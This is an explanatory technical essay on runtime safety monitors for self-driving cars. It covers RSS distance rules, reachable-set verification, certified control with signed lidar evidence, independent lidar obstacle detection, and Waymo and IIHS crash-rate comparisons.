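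A car in traffic has to keep its distance from many vehicles at once. Under RSS, a monitor can check each vehicle separately and apply the strictest limit on acceleration, so 20 nearby cars need 20 checks instead of a million combinations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose the rules carefully to make this possible. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, much as the ambulance rule conflicted with the officer rule in the hand-written planner. The monitor would then have to consider all the cars together.

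### How much depends on the assumed numbers

For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 m. Changing one number at a time gives very different distances.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| none | 79 m |
| response time of 0.3 s | 70 m |
| rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 90 m |
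| no limit on the front car's braking | 135 m |

The last row treats the front car as if it were already standing still.

Raising b_min from 4 to 6 halves the distance for the same cars and road. With cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour at the wider spacing and about 2,450 at the narrower. The choice of b_min also affects who is to blame. A driver who merges 50 m ahead of another car at the same speed has cut in recklessly if b_min is 4, but has done nothing wrong if it is 6.

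The proof holds for both settings, because these numbers are part of φ, the assumptions about the environment. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula allowed for 8, a car following at 39 m has to brake at about 7 m/s² instead of 6 to avoid hitting it, which may be possible on dry tarmac with good tyres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A higher b_max covers more of what real drivers do, but it makes the car more defensive. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ between robots and humans and between dry roads, wet roads and ice. The monitor would then also need to detect ice on the road.

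### New road layouts and manoeuvres

In the 2017 paper, RSS needs more definitions as it covers more situations. A single lane needs one numbered definition, the safe distance. A road with several parallel lanes needs ten, because two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and RSS has to define both. The duty to compensate for other people's mistakes brings the total to 13. Junctions need still more, and the sixteenth definition covers only which of two cars on different routes is in front.

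Junctions are difficult because the routes have different shapes. Relative to a main road, a car approaching on a side road is moving sideways at high speed, so the lane rules would make main-road traffic slow down for it even though the side-road car has a stop sign. The rules for two routes can also conflict over where a car should steer.

An RSS rule pairs a condition that the monitor can check now with a response that is safe whenever the condition holds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that engineers must design and prove such a rule for each driving scenario. Applying a rule outside its scenario can be dangerous. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which a simulated car guarded by a library of RSS rules still behaved dangerously at an intersection, where the library was essentially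 applying the following-distance rule.

Haydon and colleagues then derived a rule for one intersection in a country that drives on the left, where a car turns right across the path of an oncoming car. The only response they considered was braking as hard as possible. Their model has six parts, covering the position, speed and response time of each car. Their program worked backwards from the collisions in this model to find a condition under which none can happen. The program took a couple of minutes and used a few simple hints from the researchers.

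They tested the condition on 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, with eight different behaviours of the oncoming car for each:

| | No crash in any of the eight runs | Crash in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Condition met | 2,296 | 0 |
| Condition not met | 62 | 558 |

The condition missed no crashes, and one in ten of its alarms was unnecessary. But the result covers only one layout, two cars and one evasive manoeuvre. Accelerating to clear the intersection would require another derivation. Twenty layouts with five responses each would require 100 derivations. These would take only a few hours of computing, so most of the labour would go into describing each layout and deciding what to assume about the other driver.

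Some manoeuvres require the car to reach a goal as well as avoid a crash. A robotaxi leaving its ODD may have to cross two lanes and stop on the shoulder, and a monitor that only keeps safe distances may never get it there. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS so that a rule can also guarantee that the car reaches its goal. The method splits the manoeuvre into stages and works backwards from the last, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains.

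Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and takes three seconds to change lanes:

1. To stop at the chosen spot, it needs 50 m, so it must be fully on the shoulder at least 50 m before the spot.
2. Changing onto the shoulder takes 60 m, so it must be in the next lane 110 m before the spot.
3. The earlier lane change takes another 60 m, so it must begin at least 170 m before the spot.

Each stage also has its own conditions about gaps to other vehicles. The approach extends a method from the 1960s for proving programs correct, in which each step must establish the conditions the next step needs. Engineers can prove a stage once and reuse the proof in other long manoeuvres. In experiments, Hasuo and colleagues found that the extended rules helped a car avoid collisions and reach its goal.

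Hasuo expects a comprehensive set of rules to take "an enormous effort", but gives two reasons for starting anyway. Each rule only has to be proved once, so the collection can only grow, and people could use it for decades. Developers can also use an incomplete collection in a Simplex design, where the monitor protects the car in the scenarios it covers and the car relies on the complex driver alone in the others. The second reason is weaker in the long tail, because the scenarios without a rule will mostly be rare ones, where the complex driver is also least reliable.

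The collection should at least be easier to extend than a planner's rules. A car with three proved ways out of a situation needs only one of them to be available, so adding a fourth gives it more freedom without invalidating the others. The monitor still gets larger with each rule, and it has to recognise which scenario the car is in.

### Reachable sets and fail-safe manoeuvres

Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there are too many scenarios to verify in advance, even after grouping similar ones. They propose checking each plan while driving, just before the car follows it. Althoff and Dolan presented an earlier version of the idea in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), which reports test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

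The method calculates the set of all positions each road user could occupy at each moment, called a reachable set. If the car's planned position never overlaps another road user's set, the two can't collide, as long as the sets are correct. But the sets grow quickly. If an oncoming car may speed up or slow down by 4 m/s², the range of places it could be is 4 m long after one second and 36 m after three. In city traffic, a plan that looks several seconds ahead will often cross another road user's set, and a monitor that rejected every such plan would rule out a lot of ordinary driving.

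Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, get around this by requiring only that the car always has a way out:

1. Any planner, including a learned one, proposes a plan.
2. The monitor calculates where the other road users could lawfully go.
3. It finds the last point on the plan from which the car can still escape.
4. It calculates a fail-safe manoeuvre from that point, such as braking or swerving onto the shoulder. The manoeuvre must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, usually by standing still in a suitable place.
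5. If this works, the car may follow the plan up to that point, and the monitor checks the next plan in the meantime. If it doesn't work, the car continues with the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe manoeuvre.

The car therefore never starts a plan without a verified ending, and this argument applies to trips of any length, as it does for RSS.

The best-known study of this approach is by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff (2020). According to the Technical University of Munich's article *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, their software calculates how other road users could move over the next three to six seconds. To save computing time, it uses simplified models of cars and pedestrians that can move more freely than real ones. The resulting sets of movements are larger than necessary but still include everything a real road user could lawfully do. The researchers tested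 the software in simulations built from recorded drives in Munich, and Althoff says it prevented accidents without making the car drive worse.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a real BMW 7 Series, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. The table gives three examples.

| Danger | Fail-safe manoeuvre | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| a deliberately bad planner drives at a foam car, with random speeds and swerves | stop just before it | 13 ms |
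| a simulated car cuts in and brakes hard | swerve onto the shoulder | 26 ms |
| a pedestrian steps into the lane | swerve into the next lane, then stop | 23 ms |

The first experiment is the most useful for understanding the trade-off, because the monitor kept the car safe even with a planner set up to drive badly. However, the scenes were simple, with one obstacle each.

To test the monitor in dense traffic, Pek and Althoff ran it on recordings of a human driver's four trips along a 17 km route near Munich. On the trip with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks and found no new fail-safe manoeuvre in 101 of them. They judged 47 of these alarms justified. In 26 cases the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road.

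The other 54 were false alarms, equivalent to about 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Numerical problems in the software caused 14 of them, and seven came from one car that turned into a car park. The monitor assumed the other car could drive anywhere because the car park wasn't on the map.

The remaining 33 false alarms occurred because the monitor did not yet have rules about right of way. When the BMW turned right, for instance, the monitor had to allow for an oncoming car turning left into the same road. Checking plans on the road removes the need for a proof for every scenario, but somebody still has to write down each traffic rule that limits what other road users may do. A missing rule makes the car drive too cautiously but still safely, while a wrong one may cause the monitor to approve a dangerous plan.

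### Running the checks on a car's computer

A monitor also has to finish every check on time. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes a monitor called the Supervisor, which checks a long list of features that contribute to safe operation. The aim is for regulators to approve the Supervisor under the strictest grade of ISO 26262 while the developer keeps updating the uncertified planner it monitors.

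Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, put a later version on a separate 800 MHz automotive processor. It checks that the car is physically able to follow the path. The curvature, for example, must not exceed

tan(maximum steering angle) / wheelbase

A car with a maximum steering angle of 35° and a wheelbase of 2.8 m has a minimum turning radius of 4 m. The monitor also rejects the planner's output if no new path arrives within a time limit, since an old path may no longer suit the traffic.

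In a comparison of 800 checks, the automotive processor took 1.1 ms on average and never more than 1.2 ms. A fast desktop computer averaged 0.17 ms but once took 1.5 ms. The automotive processor is the better choice for a monitor because its longest time is shorter and much easier to predict.

But the processor was too weak to calculate reachable sets, so Moller and colleagues left out collision checks. Their monitor could therefore approve a smooth, well-timed path that hits the vehicle ahead. Pek and Althoff's monitor does check for collisions, but it ran on a desktop-class processor with 64 GB of memory. Faster automotive chips should narrow this gap in computing power.

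### Traffic rules as formulas

Safe distances and reachable sets don't cover most of the highway code. If a freeway lane is closed with cones but empty, a car could enter it without coming near anybody. A monitor would reject that path only if somebody had added a rule about closed lanes.

Some researchers are translating written requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities such as speed and distance change over time. ISO 34502, a standard for assessing the safety of automated vehicles, describes hazardous scenarios in ordinary English. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2024) announced a translation of these scenarios into formulas, so that everyone interprets them the same way. A dangerous cut-in might become "another car enters the lane, and within two seconds the gap is below the safe distance". A computer can then search hours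 of recorded driving for events that match the formula.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Mansion and colleagues, 2024) builds such formulas from reusable parts, including the RSS safe distance. Reusing parts saves work, but the formulas also inherit the braking rates that RSS assumes, so the choice of b_min can decide whether a cut-in counts as a hazard.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS defines its distances with exact equations, but that the original RSS paper doesn't state the rules themselves in formal logic. A computer therefore can't work out the rules' consequences, such as whether two duties conflict. RSS also permits drivers to be assertive and requires them not to be aggressive, but ordinary logic has no symbols for permission and duty.

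Many traffic laws are vague on purpose. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (2024) describes a monitor that interprets ambiguous rules using numerical thresholds based on how people drive. The researchers tested it on recordings of Chinese drivers and in a real vehicle. This approach makes sense for a law that requires a "reasonable" distance, because courts also consider what drivers normally do. It would work badly for stop signs if, as Elluswamy says, hardly any drivers come to a full stop.

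### Caution in dense traffic

A common objection to these monitors is that a car obeying cautious formulas will get stuck. Moller and colleagues say that methods such as RSS may be overly conservative on real roads. At 10 m/s, the RSS distance with the first set of numbers above is about 14 m. Another car fits easily into that gap, and each time one moves in, the robotaxi has to drop back.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated that overly cautious rules would block traffic, so they rejected one that let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust. RSS lets a car merge if the driver behind can respond with reasonable braking. Regulators can also choose less cautious numbers. Raising b_min, the minimum braking expected of the rear car, to 6 m/s² shrinks the required gap from 14 m to 9 m.

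Another remedy is to give the car more ways to avoid a collision. Hasuo cites work that allows swerving as well as braking, which lets the car follow more closely when the next lane is free. But this requires a new rule and a new proof, and the monitor must also track the next lane. The right-of-way rules that would have prevented most of the false alarms near Munich would likewise need new proofs and more monitoring. So the objection is partly an argument for larger rule sets, and a developer can't fully have both a small monitor and a car that drives less cautiously.

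### When other people break the rules

Pek and Althoff have a different objection, that RSS relies on other drivers to follow common sense, and they may not. The fifth rule of RSS partly answers this. If another driver misbehaves, the car must assume that driver will carry on in the same way, and look for an evasive manoeuvre that does not break its duties to anybody else.

Their own method relies on other people obeying the law, although its prediction can adjust when somebody visibly doesn't. It also relies on assumed top speeds. The settings for the BMW experiments capped pedestrians at 2 m/s, but someone running for a bus can easily reach 4 m/s. After one second, that person would be 2 m outside the area the monitor had calculated.

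The intersection proof similarly assumes that the oncoming driver will brake if the turning car is in the way, and the tests allowed 0.3 seconds for a response. Moller and colleagues put human reaction times at 0.7 to 1.5 seconds. At 18 m/s, the highest speed in the tests, a car travels another 7 to 22 m in the extra time. Engineers could rederive the condition with a longer response time, but it would then rule out more turns.

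Every monitor needs assumptions of this kind. On a two-lane road, any oncoming car could swerve across the centre line at the last moment, and a monitor that allowed for this would never let the self-driving car pass oncoming traffic.

Pek and Althoff say that if a collision happens anyway, the developer can prove that somebody else broke the traffic rules. Hasuo similarly argues for using RSS to decide who is liable. Assigning blame this way helps courts and manufacturers, but not a pedestrian who ran into the road. But because the assumptions are written as numbers, a company with a large fleet can count how often pedestrians move faster than 2 m/s or drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², and adjust the limits.

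## Checking safety without trusting the perception software

A monitor that applies these rules to the driving software's list of objects can't protect anybody missing from that list. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes, all with public investigation reports, of cars under automated control. In three, the software failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

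Software can also lose track of someone it has already detected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox says its robotaxis could, in rare cases, start moving from a stop while no longer detecting a person lying right beside them.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the car can't easily notice such errors, because it has no true list of objects to compare with its own. One remedy is to give the monitor its own perception software, but the monitor then has to interpret raw sensor data, which is the job that made the main software large and hard to verify.

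### Three properties that conflict

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant, and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is small enough for proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous, and a sensitive one prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor in a self-driving car can't have all three properties.

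A monitor can be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening, and either design is trivial to verify. Automatic emergency braking is a more useful compromise, but it isn't fully sensitive because it may brake too late to prevent a crash. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive when it uses the car's full perception system, but that system then becomes part of the trusted base.

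Jackson and colleagues use falling snow as their main example. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than a set share of lidar readings from the lane ahead are closer than the car's stopping distance. Snowflakes reflect 5% of the beams, and a motorcycle would block 4%. The limit has to be below 4% to detect the motorcycle on a clear day but at least 5% to let the car drive on an empty road in snow, so no single limit works for both.

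A better monitor would filter out the snow. Jackson and colleagues used a filter that counts the other readings near each one and discards readings with few neighbours, because snowflakes are scattered and most solid objects are not. But a thin branch also produces sparse readings, so the filter might discard it too. To verify this monitor, engineers would have to prove that the filter never removes a real obstacle.

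The argument is informal, and it doesn't show that the three properties conflict everywhere. For example, a developer whose ODD excludes snow doesn't need the filter. The main difficulty is specifying the filter, because nobody has a formula that separates snow from branches in lidar data. Size is less of a problem, since a snow filter is far smaller than a driving stack.

### How certified control works

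Jackson and colleagues' answer, certified control, leaves the interpretation to the main driving software and makes that software supply evidence for its conclusion:

1. The lidar signs each reading, using a secret key to calculate a code that goes with it. If the driving software alters or invents a reading, the code no longer matches.
2. The driving software decides to continue ahead. It selects readings that show the lane is clear up to the stopping distance, and leaves out those it thinks are snow.
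3. It sends the selected readings and the proposed action to the monitor in a package called a certificate.
4. The monitor checks the signatures and tests the readings.
5. If they pass, the car continues. If they fail, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one, such as braking.

A lidar reading is good evidence that nothing solid stood between the sensor and the point of reflection, because the light travelled there and back. The monitor requires every reading to come from at least the stopping distance away. The readings must also reach from one side of the lane to the other and from top to bottom, with only small gaps between neighbouring readings.

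The readings come from different distances, so the monitor first projects them onto an imaginary upright plane at the stopping distance. If that distance is 40 m, the beam for a reading 80 m ahead and 1 m to the right crosses the plane 0.5 m to the right. Suppose neighbouring readings in a row are never more than 0.2 m apart on the plane. An object wider than 0.2 m and tall enough to reach the row would then block at least one beam. Since all the beams got past the plane, there is no such object between the car and the plane.

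The driving software can't make the road look emptier by leaving readings out. If it mistakes a branch for snow and omits those readings, the remaining readings have a gap and fail the density test. If it omits readings from real snowflakes, the beams that passed between the flakes should still be dense enough to pass, unless the snow is very heavy.

Checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as in Sha's sorting example. In snow, the driving software can use any method, including a neural network, to choose its readings, while the monitor only compares numbers.

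Some conclusions have no short evidence. Jackson and colleagues give the example of comparing two graphs, or sets of points joined by lines. One matching of the points shows that they have the same structure, but showing that they differ seems to require ruling out every matching. On the road, lidar readings can show that a lane is clear now, but no set of readings proves that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb. The lidar certificate does not cover movement, so a cyclist just outside the lane could ride into it a moment after the check. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to certificates for crossing traffic.

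*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for checking evidence supplied with each output. It concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all valid behaviours of arbitrarily high complexity. This result only weakly supports certified control, because a car's behaviour has limited complexity and the practical obstacles to verifying it appear well before this theoretical limit.

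### Confetti, cables and 32 lines of code

Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a real lidar. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. With suitable filter settings, the driving software filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the remaining readings as evidence of a clear path. They then hung plastic cables to imitate fallen branches and altered the driving software to wrongly filter out the cables. The monitor found the gaps in the readings and rejected the certificate.

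These tests show that the method can work, but Jackson and colleagues give no rates of missed obstacles or needless stops. The lidar on the car also didn't sign its readings. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 readings with a shared secret took 1.4 ms, so signatures shouldn't add much delay.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the driving software's part of the work. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those lines, and the code that builds the certificate has only 98, so the ratio of nearly 70 to 1 exaggerates the difference in what people had to write. Counting the libraries is still fair, because a monitor that did its own filtering in the same way would have them in its trusted base. At the rate of the seL4 proof, verifying all 2,162 lines would take about six person-years, which is a lot of work but possible. The monitor would save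 far more verification work if a neural network selected the evidence.

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the 32 lines carry out the three tests correctly. The proof covers a slightly later version than the one they ran on the car. In the earlier version, the monitor also had to sort the readings, and moving the sorting to the driving software made the proof nearly trivial.

They also had to prove that passing the tests means the road is clear. The main step is to show that if neighboring points along a line are never more than a certain distance apart, any segment longer than that distance must contain one of them. They proved this by hand and used the solver Z3 to check it for every number of points from 3 to 99.

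The step from a line to a two-dimensional lane contains a small mistake. A reading may lie slightly above or below the stated height of its row. Jackson and colleagues say the certificate rules out any object that is wide enough and taller than the row spacing plus one such deviation. But the upper row's readings can be too high while the lower row's are too low, so the limit should include two deviations. With rows 0.3 m apart and a permitted deviation of 0.05 m, the gap can be 0.4 m instead of 0.35 m. Raising the limit easily fixes this. The Z3 check couldn't reveal the mistake because it covered only points on a line, and the proof of the code couldn't because the code meets its specification.

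### What the evidence can't show

The lidar can miss an object that is narrow or short enough to fit between its readings. A signpost may fit between two neighbouring readings in a row, and a pole lying across the road may fit between two rows. The gaps between rows are the bigger problem at a distance because the lidar's beams spread out. Beams 2 degrees apart are 1.4 m apart at 40 m. A lidar with more beams would help but cost more.

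The certificate also contains no information about what an object is. A paper bag can block the same beams as a rock, so the monitor will stop the car for both.

Poor evidence causes needless stops too. If a bug in the snow filter discards too many good readings, the monitor rejects the certificate even when the road is empty. Certified control therefore doesn't support all three properties equally. Proof supports the monitor's correctness and its sensitivity to sufficiently large obstacles. But its tolerance depends on unverified driving software, and developers can only measure how often that software fails to supply good evidence.

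Evidence is weaker still for things that matter by convention, such as lane markings. Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate that contains a signed camera image and the proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that they match bright lines or edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, it caught several wrong lane lines, but it failed when queuing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. The check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a car.

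Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look just like a lane line. A third certificate therefore adds lidar readings to show that the proposed lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the pair. But the monitor had to rely on the driving software's estimate of where the ground was, so that estimate became part of the trusted base.

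An end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering and braking, may supply no evidence because it never selects readings that show the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues assume that a logical argument can justify the main software's decisions, but acknowledge that end-to-end learning may not fit this assumption.

A developer could add a separate program to collect the evidence. The monitor's check doesn't rely on the program that prepares a certificate being correct, so this program could be large and unverified. It would still need the network's intended path as input, and the car would need a sensor that measures distance directly. A car with only cameras lacks such a sensor, because a single pixel doesn't show how far away anything is.

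### Giving the monitor its own lidar

Other researchers have tried to make independent perception simple enough to verify. Bansal and colleagues observe that a car doesn't need to know what an obstacle is to avoid hitting it. Their system, Perception Simplex, looks for obstacles that the main software missed and brakes if one poses a risk of collision. It detects them with an older lidar algorithm that doesn't use a neural network.

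The algorithm compares readings from beams stacked one above another. On a flat road, the line between neighbouring readings is horizontal. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the line between their readings is vertical. The slope therefore rises from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more. The algorithm reports an obstacle whenever the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, so it will always report the surface.

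This gives a guaranteed detection range and therefore a safe speed. The car must be able to stop within the range:

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate) ≤ detection range − safety margin

For an object 0.75 m tall, such as the back of a car, the settings in Bansal and colleagues' simulation imply a range of about 21 m. With a delay of 0.01 s and braking at 7.5 m/s², the safe speed is 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. Below that speed, the system did as well in simulation as a car that braked fully from the start.

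The guarantee assumes that solid objects return the lidar's beams, but very transparent, absorbent or reflective surfaces may not. Rain, smoke, dust and fog also interfere. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range from 100 m to 10 m, which lowers the safe speed to about 12 m/s. Dense fog cuts the range to 1 m, and the algorithm then can't work at all because even the lowest beam meets the road 3.9 m away.

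Bansal and colleagues also tried the algorithm on recordings from Waymo cars in clear weather. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, a program counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected them too, but the program hadn't counted them, mostly because the labels were inaccurate. Even if the 7,565 cases were independent tests, finding no misses would only show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500, and they weren't independent, since the same vehicles appear in many successive frames.

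The proof covers how the algorithm separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group readings and remove false alarms. Those steps make the monitor tolerant, but a mistake in them could make it discard a real obstacle. So the conflict that Jackson and colleagues described remains, but in a smaller piece of software.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to make the same monitor less cautious. They put an undetected obstacle in the lane next to the car's. The original monitor braked so readily that the car finished only one of ten runs. When the monitor also received lane positions from the learned driving software, the car finished seven. The car had no collisions with either version. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in all ten runs using the learned software alone, while both versions of the monitor stopped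 the car every time.

They also proved that a monitor may use a learned output only if the main obstacle detector doesn't depend on it. If a faulty image-cleaning step feeds both the detector and the monitor, the same fault can make both fail. The monitor may use lane positions if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. The monitor's original guarantee then still holds when only obstacle detection fails.

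However, the safety guarantee then depends on correct lane detection. If lane detection wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the monitor may release the accelerator instead of braking. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, but their equations show that the added link can increase the risk when both functions fail. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

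The learned software in these tests was TransFuser++, an end-to-end network that happened to produce lane positions the monitor could use. It could not receive the monitor's findings and plan around them. A separate test used a planner that could, and in 29 of 39 runs the car got past an obstacle that its own software had missed.

### Crossing pedestrians and industrial monitors

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that considers moving objects. It has its own low-mounted lidar and a small computer, and takes only the planned path from the main software. It watches the strip of road that the car's body will sweep over. In tests on tight bends, a monitor using a simpler four-sided region detected an obstacle at the edge of the path too late in many trials, and 36% of all trials ended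 in a collision. Using the exact strip prevented all of these collisions.

They then simulated 200,000 encounters of each of two kinds, at up to 30 km/h.

| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Small object crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Share in which the monitor ordered braking | 99.95% | 75.8% |
| Harmless encounters | 18 | 71,497 |
| Needless braking | 4 | 799 (1.12%) |

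The monitor almost always responded to a braking vehicle but failed to respond to a quarter of the avoidable crossing collisions. Pan and colleagues chose this balance to limit false alarms, and expect the main software to handle most crossings. The monitor usually waits for several lidar scans to agree before it brakes, which filters out noise but delays braking. In crossings, it ordered braking only 0.35 seconds before impact on average, and the brakes took 0.2 seconds to engage, so not every order would have prevented a crash. The simulation supplied object positions with some added noise, so these misses come from the decision rule alone. Errors in interpreting real lidar data would cause more.

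Developers can simplify a monitor's perception much further. The rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) has a safety monitor that reduces the lidar scan to three distances, measured straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. Three numbers are easy to reason about, but they leave out an object's shape and width, so this monitor would be of little use on a busy street.

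Zoox, by contrast, includes deep learning in its safety monitor. In CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company says that an independent collision check uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's path is safe. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the perception for its collision-avoidance system combines interpretable geometric algorithms with deep learning. This monitor can probably recognise more dangers than one that relies on geometry alone, but the learned part brings back the problem of verifying a neural network.

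Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, keep a neural network as the detector and try to limit the effect of its errors. They build a model of the car and its detector in which each probability is a range instead of a single number. A model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events in the model, can then calculate the highest chance of a collision that the ranges allow. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the model is unlikely to be too optimistic, and tested the method on automatic braking with the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator. The result is a probability rather than a guarantee for each drive, and it applies to real roads only if the detector makes errors there about as often as it did in the data used to build the model.

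## Using tests, road miles and safety cases where proof is out of reach

Nobody can prove how often a detector will miss a pedestrian on real roads, but a developer can drive cars on those roads and record what happens. The outcomes that matter most are rare, so estimating how often they occur takes a very large number of miles.

### How many miles it takes

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. A developer who wants to show that its car does at least as well can start by supposing that it doesn't. If the car causes deaths at a rate r per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk, the chance of driving N miles without a death is exp(−rN). Once that chance falls to 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is below r:

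exp(−rN) = 0.05

N = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

If r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, N is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock give this figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, and calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same formula gives only 3.9 million miles for injuries.

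A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 580 million. Even a car 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that reliably telling such a car from the human average would take 11 billion miles, and that detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

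Researchers have concluded that test driving alone can't establish the death rate of self-driving cars before a company releases them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. It may be impossible to measure the cars' safety until large numbers of them are on the road, but a bad crash by an immature system could turn the public against the whole industry.

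### Waymo's crash record

A commercial service can collect more miles than a test fleet. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
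|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the usual formula for rare events and do not include any uncertainty in the human rate, so they are somewhat too narrow.

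The human rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate in the "any injury" row, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. After 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer crashes with any injury, so the result has changed little while the mileage has grown 38-fold and the service has spread to new cities.

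The evidence on serious injuries is strong. Even if the human rate were half as high, three crashes would still be a reduction of about 90%. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The 275-million-mile test doesn't settle the question either, because it requires a record without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The Waymo car was not to blame, but the human figure of 1.09 also counts deaths regardless of blame.

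The upper end of the interval for serious crashes is about one per 31 million miles. The crash total includes every rare situation the cars met, as often as they met it, so rare situations can't have been causing much serious injury on those streets. But it doesn't show which situations the cars handle badly. A kind of event that arises once every 100 million miles has about a 7% chance of never having happened to the fleet. The closed-lane incidents behind the November recall would not appear in the table, because they took place on freeways and nobody crashed.

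### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The IIHS team therefore read the companies' descriptions of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of 736 crashes.

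That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though that figure is based on two Waymo crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's small gap may come from inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable.

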